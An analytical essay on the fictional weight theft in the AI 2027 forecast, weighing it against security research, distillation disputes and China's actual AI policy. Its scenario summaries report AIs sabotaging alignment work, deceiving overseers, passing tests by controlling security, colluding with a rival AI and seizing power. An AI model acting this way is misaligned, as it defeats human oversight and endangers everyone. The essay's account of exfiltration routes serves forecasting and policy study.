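# The US–China race and the DeepCent weight theft in AI 2027

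## What AI 2027 says happens between the United States and China

*AI 2027* is a forecast that five authors wrote as a month-by-month story and published on 3 April 2025. In the story, China steals an advanced AI model from OpenBrain, the leading American developer, in February 2027. OpenBrain and the Chinese AI company DeepCent are both fictional. The theft is a forecast, not a reported event, and as of December 2026 its date is still two months away.

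In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invented OpenBrain and DeepCent to avoid singling out a real company. They had DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese developers in mind for DeepCent. The theft matters to the plot mainly because it leaves China close behind. When OpenBrain's staff later find signs that their newest model is working against them, fear of losing to China is a large part of why the company keeps using it.

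The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit that forecasts the course of AI. According to the project's *About Us*, he wrote the content with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more readable. They wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and began again. The web edition, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, credits about 25 tabletop exercises (group simulations of how advanced AI might arrive) and feedback from more than 100 people. On the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026), Lifland said the team wrote the scenario because they did not think there were good ones that tried to play events all the way through.

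A trained AI model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called its *weights*, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. *Compute* is the processing power available for training and running models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, measures it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to have the goals and follow the rules its developers intend.

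Most of the story in AI 2027 depends on the *progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster a developer improves its algorithms with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. At 10, a month produces as much as ten months would. The multiplier doesn't count progress from more compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of current progress to compute and half to better algorithms, so by its arithmetic a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

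### From China's lag to the theft

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, or some three million H100-equivalents. Its chips are a mix of smuggled ones, older ones and domestically made ones about three years behind the best. DeepCent does impressive work with what it has but is about six months behind OpenBrain.

China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, commits to a national AI effort. The country's AI companies first share ideas, and by the end of the year they also share weights and divide tasks between their data centres. Over a year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent. The collective uses almost half of China's AI compute from the start, and more than 80% of new chips go to a Centralised Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site has enough electricity for the largest centralised cluster in the world,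 but is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it.

China's models are still weaker after the companies merge. In AI 2027, models do a growing share of AI research, so a developer with a worse model also improves more slowly, and China is falling further behind on algorithms. Its intelligence agencies believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. The Party leadership therefore has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a more valuable model, by which time OpenBrain's defences might be too good. Agent-1, which OpenBrain uses for its own research, made the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026.

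Chinese intelligence holds off on stealing Agent-1 and gets a more capable model by waiting. AI 2027 estimates that by January 2027 the latest Agent-1 can double OpenBrain's algorithmic progress and Agent-2 can triple it. OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government in February. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but these come too late to prevent a theft. Chinese spies and hackers copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags the transfer, so the Americans know almost at once what has happened and who was probably behind it.

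The White House puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do no serious immediate damage. By this point, China has 40% of its AI compute inside the Tianwan zone and has cut the site off from outside networks. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips.

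DeepCent has stolen a snapshot of Agent-2, which OpenBrain continues to retrain every day. In March OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human. DeepCent has about half of OpenBrain's compute, spread over a mixture of chips that are on average worse and harder to connect. Agent-2 is good at fixing this sort of engineering problem, and within a month or so DeepCent runs its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans run theirs, though it still has far fewer of them.

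### What two months are worth

By August 2027 OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI compute and a progress multiplier of 25. DeepCent has 10% and a multiplier of 10, and is two months behind. (The text gives the 10% both to DeepCent and to China as a whole. A footnote puts about three quarters of Chinese compute at DeepCent's disposal, which would make its own share nearer 7.5%.)

At a constant multiplier of 25, OpenBrain's two-month lead amounts to 2 × 25 = 50 months of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace, or a little over four years. DeepCent, at a constant multiplier of 10, needs five months to make the same progress. It therefore reaches OpenBrain's August position five months after OpenBrain did, so the lead grows from two months to five even if DeepCent makes no mistakes.

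The four-year figure is somewhat high even under the scenario's own assumptions. OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10 in June. If it rose steadily to 25 by August, the two months would contain about 35 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or about three years. The gap in overall capability is smaller still, because the multiplier excludes compute, which grows at its normal speed. If half of progress is sped up 25 times and the other half not at all, two months equal roughly 26 ordinary months. Kokotajlo and colleagues also warn that research runs into diminishing returns at any speed.

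A gap of two or three years of technology is still large between rivals, which explains why the characters behave as they do. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in cyberwar. Scott Alexander, announcing the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, summarised the theft as letting China maintain "near-parity". That is fair in calendar time, since the gap has shrunk from six months to two, but it overstates how close China is in research. In AI 2027, DeepCent moves at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute. The stolen model lets China do better research with the chips it has but doesn't give it more of them, and with new American export restrictions on chips, the gap is more likely to widen than to close.

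So both governments start to plan for escalation. The White House considers seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute to 50%, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. In China, the doves suggest another theft, perhaps by physically entering a data centre, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. Because China is behind, it has the more obvious interest in an arms control treaty. It approaches American diplomats about one without success, because the US government would rather extend its lead.

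### The vote and the two endings

In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers find indirect evidence that it is sabotaging some of their alignment work, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo about it to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials then has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent still two months behind. The story splits into two endings at this vote, with the committee deciding 6–4 to continue in the race ending and 6–4 against in the slowdown ending.

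After a vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader asks for a treaty to pause AI development and offers large concessions. He knows that American AI could soon bring down his government, and his safety researchers have frightened him about misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees.

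From this point, the rivalry helps the AIs. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrible new weapons and that only Agent-5 can counter them, and the Chinese AIs make an equivalent case in Beijing. Each country rapidly builds robot factories and automated weapons under its AI's direction. DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, recognises that Agent-5 is doing what it would do itself, and the two agree to support each other against the humans.

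In 2029 the two governments sign a peace treaty. They agree to end the arms build-up and to replace both countries' AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish. International monitors watch the replacement. But the treaty is really a compromise between the two AIs, which are both misaligned. They design Consensus-1, it inherits their aims, and no rival AI is left to check it. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

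China plays a larger part in the slowdown ending. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a model called Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up, as those who voted against the slowdown had feared.

The United States recovers its position by concentrating compute at OpenBrain. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the five trailing American projects and have most of their chips sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half of the world's AI compute, five times as much as DeepCent. China expects to lose, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint international project and an inspection agency, but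 agree on nothing. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, while American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese project by 40%.

DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned much as Agent-4 was, but it has no lead that would give it time to find out. Its leaders pick a quick fix that everyone present hopes will work, but it fails. At a summit in June 2028, the Americans warn the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably deceiving them, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick, but they do run a set of tests the Americans propose. DeepCent-2 passes, possibly because it is already in charge of security at the data centres where the tests run.

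In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers a bargain to Safer-4, OpenBrain's newest model, which in this ending is aligned with its American overseers. DeepCent-2 does not care about China. It wants resources for its own projects, and it will cooperate on Earth in exchange for a smaller share of outer space. The two AIs present the bargain publicly as a peace treaty and, as in the other ending, design a Consensus-1 to enforce it. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, but DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030 protests break out in China, the government's AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries then join a world government that is nominally the United Nations but obviously controlled by the United States.

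The slowdown ending of AI 2027 is only partly a happy one, because humans, or at least some Americans, stay in control, but the Chinese state disappears after its own AI betrays it.

### How literally the authors mean it

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single most likely one, for the arrival of AI that outperforms people across the board. Their medians were later, but many readers took 2027 as their best estimate. (With a median of 2028, a forecaster thinks the event is as likely to come after 2028 as before.) At publication, Kokotajlo's median for the rapid takeoff the story describes was 2028, and the other contributors' medians fell in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The AI Futures Project added a note about the modal year to the website in November 2025, but the confusion continued. *Clarifying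 how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a later post from the team, says that the Guardian, the Washington Post and other newspapers compared the old most likely year with newer medians, which made the forecast seem to have moved further than it had. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its timelines have since become slightly shorter.

AI 2027 aims for predictive accuracy, and its website describes the scenario as "not a recommendation or exhortation." Its authors say the slowdown choice is better than the race choice at the October vote, but they do not endorse either branch as a plan. They think the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and they left their own policy proposals to later work. In the AI Futures Project's account of its scenario work, they call the endings a "very tentative best-guess answer."

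AI 2027 warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that the 2027 advances could come up to five times slower or faster. Yet the tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project runs for visitors starts in April 2027, after China has stolen the weights, because the authors regard this as the last moment in the story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". One of their reasons is that no AI company is likely to have security good enough to stop China in the near future.

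## Could China steal the weights of a leading US model?

Most security specialists who have looked at the question think a determined state could steal a leading American model. They usually discuss it using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), for which the research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. The report sorts attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into a single operation, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

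| Level | Attacker it should keep out | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
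| SL4 | State-backed groups on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can run more than 100 of the $10 million operations a year, but only a handful of the billion-dollar ones. A developer at SL3 is therefore exposed to attacks that such a state carries out routinely, and a leading AI model would be worth far more than $10 million to that state.

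In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. Except when a model is serving users, SL5 requires its weights to be kept on a network with no connection to the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security (SL3 requires two). Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities, which would have to operate with limited connectivity and fixed software.

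### The forecast behind the theft

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), another supplement to AI 2027, applies this scale to the story. Dean adds that a developer has reached a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping that level's class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. He put start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, and thought Google might already be at level 3. He saw insiders as the start-ups' main weakness, because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could work with the weights.

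Dean expected the leading US company to reach security level 3 in 2026 and still be there in early 2027, when China steals Agent-2 in the scenario. The spies have insider access, and OpenBrain notices the transfer too late to stop it. The government then makes security a top priority, and OpenBrain goes from level 3 to level 5 in about twelve months, finishing in December 2027.

Dean drew on two anonymous polls for several of these judgements. The first had 27 respondents at an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Twenty-one agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Seventeen agreed that no company would reach SL5 without government help and either a legal requirement or strong incentives. Fifteen disagreed that a government effort with a budget above $100 billion could get a whole AI developer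 to SL5 in under six months.

The 78% in the first result is the share of respondents who thought a theft more likely than not, or something close to that, rather than the probability of a theft. They had chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so people who worry about theft were probably overrepresented, and because the poll was anonymous, nobody can check how many of them had dealt with state hackers. The question also covered every state and a period of five years. The poll is reasonable evidence that people close to the problem considered the defences weak, but it provides very little evidence about whether China will act in February 2027.

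The second poll, in January 2025, had only ten participants. They gave a 47% chance that the US government would discover a theft of weights within a month, and a 42% chance that the planned Stargate data centre, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised both figures, arguing that AI advances faster and the government is more involved in his scenario. That may be fair, but it means the fictional Americans detect the theft sooner and secure their models faster than his respondents expected. If the forecast is biased, it therefore probably overstates US security.

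### Why weights are harder to take than secrets

A rival could also steal the research ideas that go into a model. Dean thinks this is much easier, mainly because ideas take up so little data. He counts a developer's secrets as lost if an attacker gets one kilobyte of the ten most important written in the past month. One kilobyte is a paragraph of text. For weights, the comparable figure is about two terabytes a month. Dean calls this a difference of around a million times, but by these figures it is about two billion.

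Research secrets are harder to contain than weights, which sit in a few known places on servers, because an employee can memorise a paragraph and repeat it to a new employer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to research secrets with the help of 20 experts and listed 44 ways they can leak. The experts worried most about people, including staff who let something slip in conversation or at a conference. Keeping secrets from a top-priority state operation could require travel bans, on-site living quarters and isolated buildings that take years to approve and build.

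Spies on the staff threaten both. Dean assumes that 0.5% of the employees with privileged access at the leading US company (five of 1,000) were leaking to China in 2024, willingly or under coercion, and that the share peaks at 1% (20 of 2,000) in 2026. He based the starting rate roughly on the number of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project.

The second poll offers a rough check. Its participants gave a 51% chance that a US government project with 200 top AI researchers, chosen to avoid spies and people under coercion, would still include at least one. (They gave 32% for a Chinese project.) If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, 51% corresponds to a rate of about 0.36% per person, which is not far from Dean's 0.5%. Still, one wartime project and ten people's guesses are weak evidence. *America's Superintelligence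 Project* (2025), a report on what a government-backed AI programme would need, is much more confident and describes all the frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated". Even if that is right, a spy inside a company would not necessarily be able to copy its best model.

The size of the weights is also why OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 from being stolen in the scenario. After the theft of Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the high-bandwidth connections out of its data centres. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and AI 2027 estimates that stealing it the same way would take more than three months, at a rate of at most about 3.3 terabytes a month. Copying Agent-2 took less than two hours. China could still mount a larger and more invasive operation, but American intelligence is confident it would see one coming.

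Some of the experts RAND interviewed called such limits an incredibly useful protection that would barely interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work.

### Would China steal only once?

In an online discussion of AI 2027, a pseudonymous critic called lc said it was naive to think China would manage to steal weights only once or twice. In the story, China is determined and well funded, has people inside the company, and already understands how the models were made. It could also train its own model on the outputs of an American one, a method called *distillation* that doesn't require the weights.

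Dean largely conceded the point about repeated theft. He found it very plausible that China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4, and said the decision had been a toss-up when the team wrote the story. They left out a second theft for two reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China was also only two or three months behind, so a second theft would gain it too little to justify the extra time and effort.

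That second consideration fits badly with the rest of the story. At OpenBrain's August 2027 multiplier of 25, two months of research produce as much algorithmic progress as a little over four years at the ordinary pace. Some in the Chinese leadership are proposing another theft, and a short lead is valuable enough that governments are thinking about bombing data centres, so it should also be worth stealing.

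Dean also said that the team had underexplored sabotage. The scenario assumes that American and Chinese attacks on each other's projects roughly cancel out, but he was quite unsure whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. If attackers did, both projects could slow down a lot, and that would change the story more than a second theft would.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, found the security forecast vaguely plausible but came to expect a second theft. He had become less optimistic about upload limits because developers were moving towards smaller models that get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. He also thought thieves might be able to compress a model further than the scenario assumes. He guessed that China would steal at least what Agent-3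 or Agent-4 had gained from reinforcement learning, and probably the full weights too.

The arithmetic supports him. A cap of 3.3 terabytes a month would delay the theft of a ten-terabyte file by about three months, but a one-terabyte version could be taken in about nine days. Dean's own forecast has the leading model shrinking from ten terabytes in April 2027 to five in December, which would halve the delay even without compression. However, as Greenblatt pointed out, OpenBrain has only three main models before its security becomes good, and events move so fast that there is time for only a few months-long operations, so "once or twice" could mean most of the models worth stealing.

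### The record to December 2026

RAND counted one certain leak of a leading model by early 2024 and arguably a second, involving models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Both models ended up on the public internet, whereas an intelligence agency would not publish a model it had stolen.

In the best-known espionage case, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was involved with technology companies in China. The case fits Dean's picture of an insider who takes what is small and easy to carry. It is weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because far fewer people can copy them without setting off an alarm.

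Public cases probably understate what states do. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that stole a model would have strong reason to keep the theft secret, and the company that lost it might too.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lowest levels of secrets protection and could probably start on level 3 now. Dean had forecast level 2 for secrets at the end of 2026, which looks about right, and one level higher for weights.

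The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), from an annual review of the field, also predicts a theft of weights. It expects an AI-led cyberattack to steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model from a leading laboratory within the year. The prediction is still open. Unlike AI 2027's, it would count a theft by anyone, but only if an AI led the attack. Of the 69 earlier predictions that the review has graded, 33 came true outright, which suggests roughly even odds at best for this one.

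### Does China still need to steal a model?

Later events have supported lc's point about distillation more than the rest of the objection. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of training their own models on the results. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, Anthropic later sent a letter to two US senators attributing 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, and it helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

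By September, Anthropic had named seven Chinese laboratories it accused of distilling Claude. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, attributes 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation aimed at Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the same charge that month in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

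This last claim goes further than the published numbers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges shows how hard someone tried, but not how much their model improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for tougher policy. It argues that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against distillation and the evasion of chip export controls.

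The Chinese response has been to call the practice normal. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of the Intelligence Industry Research Institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He attributes the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and says the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to the use of fake accounts and the violation of terms of service.

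Distillation matters for AI 2027 because upload limits cannot stop it: the outputs are the product and have to leave the data centre. Dean's forecast leaves distillation out. Greenblatt thought that including it would make a moderate difference, and possibly a large one if most of a model's value comes from reinforcement learning. He expected that a distiller could copy the results of that training into a different model.

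Chinese developers' own progress also makes theft look less urgent. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, could match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Its developer, Z.AI, is one of the six companies in the government advisory, so some of that ability may come from US models. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a major leaderboard for web development, though the State of AI Report notes that this was a lead in one kind of task, not a general one.

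But distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use, and OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research. Distillation also requires training a new model, which takes time and compute and usually produces something weaker than the original, while a thief with the weights has the full model immediately and needs only enough chips to run it. So distillation and good open models reduce the incentive to steal a model that is already on sale, but they are much poorer substitutes for one that its developer keeps private. China's incentive to steal therefore grows as American companies hold back more of their best systems.

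## Would a theft lead to a race and to neglect of alignment?

In AI 2027, the theft leads to disaster only because two groups make certain decisions. China's leaders commit to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The Americans leading the race then feel so closely pursued that they keep using an AI they have reason to distrust. Either decision could happen without the other. China could invest heavily in AI without anyone in Washington ignoring a warning, and an American company could neglect safety because of competition from another American company.

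### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In the story, China commits to the race in mid-2026, more than half a year before the theft. In reality, there was little visible sign by December 2026 of the merged companies or the single giant site that AI 2027 describes. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin's spring analysis for the Asia Society, describes companies that compete far more than they coordinate. Z.AI earns over 60% of its revenue by installing systems on customers' premises, MiniMax earns about 70% by selling access to its models abroad, and Moonshot competes with both. When the US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation in September, they still listed six separate companies.

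Some developments in China partly resemble the merger in AI 2027. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that the country's latest Five-Year Plan centralises control over where companies build data centres. The government has also pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Many Chinese developers already share a good deal with each other, and with the Americans, by publishing their weights and methods. The forecast could still come true, because the merger in AI 2027 takes a year and a real one might be secret. But choosing sites for data centres is a much smaller step than putting rival companies' researchers and chips into one project.

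China is short of compute, as the scenario predicted. Graylin describes its build-out as a fraction of the size of the American one. In testimony published by Brookings, the China specialist Kyle Chan says the United States would have the decisive advantage if all that mattered were compute and the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work). These accounts fit the forecast that China would have about 12% of the world's AI compute, but they don't confirm the number.

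After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval to buy it, and by the spring Nvidia had apparently sold none there. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away would be very unlikely to turn down chips it lacked. Beijing might turn them down if it cared more about building up its own chip industry, which makes sense in a long competition but is a poor plan for a short race.

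Estimates of China's lag differ by a factor of about three. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, from cybersecurity to mathematics, and in May 2026 estimated that it was roughly eight months behind the leading American models. Graylin put the gap at two to three months that spring, down from 12–14 months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the performance difference at around 3% in October, the lowest on record.

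A 3% difference in scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores are rising, and strong models all score near the top of an easy test. CAISI's figure is more useful because it covers several kinds of work, but it describes one model and is seven months old. Comparisons of released models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that DeepSeek released R1 a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but they thought the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had something similar for months. The scenario's six-month lag before the theft is well within the range of estimates. If the lowest estimates are right, though, China is already as close to the US as DeepCent is to OpenBrain after the theft.

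China's aims are harder to measure. Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. He thinks this is partly because they lack compute and capital, and partly because Beijing wants it. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about AGI, but he does not think it is the main concern of policymakers or of the industry as a whole. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who want AI used throughout the economy, in forms they can monitor and steer. Osaji and Graylin agree that China is after more than the most powerful model, but Osaji sees a deliberate plan to spread cheap, open models abroad, while Graylin thinks companies made their models open for their own commercial reasons.

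The best evidence for a race comes from Chinese state plans. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a research organisation in Washington, traces AGI policy from local initiatives in Beijing and other provinces, beginning in 2020, to a national plan of August 2025 that tied AGI-linked targets to the country's modernisation goals. It says the Party sees frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as goals that support each other. If so, evidence that China is spreading AI through its economy is not evidence against a race.

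The plans show that officials want AGI, but not that they expect it soon or would give up much else to get it first. The handling of the H200 suggests that in early 2026 they would not give up much for it. China looks more like a determined follower than a country mobilising for superintelligence, though it could still find a stolen model very useful.

### What the authors have revised

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts for 2025, which do not include the one about China's mobilisation. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Their average is 75%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, which the team considers less informative about the pace of AI.

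The theft comes 22 months after the scenario's publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would come after about 34 months, in early 2028. The team also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, which moved the rapid takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, although its forecasts have since shortened slightly. A delay of a year or two changes little in either government's reasoning, since both respond to what the models can do.

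Another error, the size of OpenBrain's lead over its American competitors, matters more for the race. AI 2027 puts that lead at three to nine months, but its team now thinks the top American companies are within two months of each other.

In an AXRP episode published in August 2026, Eli Lifland said that on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, AI 2027 describes roughly what its authors thought most likely, with added details they knew were individually improbable. He thinks a close race between several American companies is now more likely than a single leader. The decision to make OpenBrain dominant dates from early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and was hard to change later because so much of the plot depended on it. In a closer race, companies would probably hold back their best models for less time, and no single company would have as much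 power. But they could also be more reckless, since they would be racing each other as well as China and don't trust each other.

### The argument before the vote

By September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have found that copies of Agent-4 think about deception a good deal, sometimes during unrelated work. Each anomaly could be innocent, but together they look bad. The safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable.

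In October the researchers take their case to the Oversight Committee, which will vote on Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, so continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of an AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. Slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, which would probably take military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

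The compromise is attractive because it lets the members take the warning seriously without giving up the lead. The opponents are right that a full slowdown would sacrifice much of it. A three-week pause would shorten the lead by only three weeks, but the safety team wants a new model, and in the slowdown ending, building one uses up the entire lead by December.

AI 2027 is less convincing about the treaty. In October, European governments hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins in. Fear of China explains that month's vote, but it doesn't explain why the President turns down China's offer of a pause treaty in November, when most of the American public supports talks. China's progress supposedly made it impossible for the US to stop, but by then China is asking for both countries to stop. A President might reasonably doubt that China would comply, but he doesn't give that reason in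 the story.

### A model of safety traded for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this kind of pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety makes a team slower. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

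Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. AI 2027 is closest to the case in which the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and its chance of success falls to the same level. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and is worth 1 − *e* to a rival. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*). The highest safety level that meets this condition is *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

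The leader can therefore take precautions in proportion to its lead. If Δ is proportional to the lead in months, a theft that cuts the lead from six months to two also cuts the leader's safety to a third of its earlier level, provided six months was too short for complete safety.

When *μ* = 1, dropping all precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in capability. The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for this value.

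| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, lower enmity between teams makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Teams take the fewest risks when nobody knows where anyone stands, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions further. Detecting the theft would therefore be bad for safety, since OpenBrain also learns how close China has come.

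The results depend heavily on how much speed a team gains by being careless. If capability matters four times as much (*μ* = 4), the risk for two fully hostile and fully informed teams falls from 67% to 23%. The model also assumes that teams choose once, know exactly how dangerous their choices are and make no agreements. Graylin objects to this kind of one-shot reasoning about the United States and China because the two governments can talk and watch each other over many rounds. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects and agreements as ways out of the equilibrium.

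In her essay *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued that AI development differs from an ordinary arms race, which the side that gets ahead can win, because the winner may be the AI itself. Hurrying can therefore be the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about their own side. Whether it is depends on how much a slower pace would improve safety, how bad it would be to come second, and how the others would respond.

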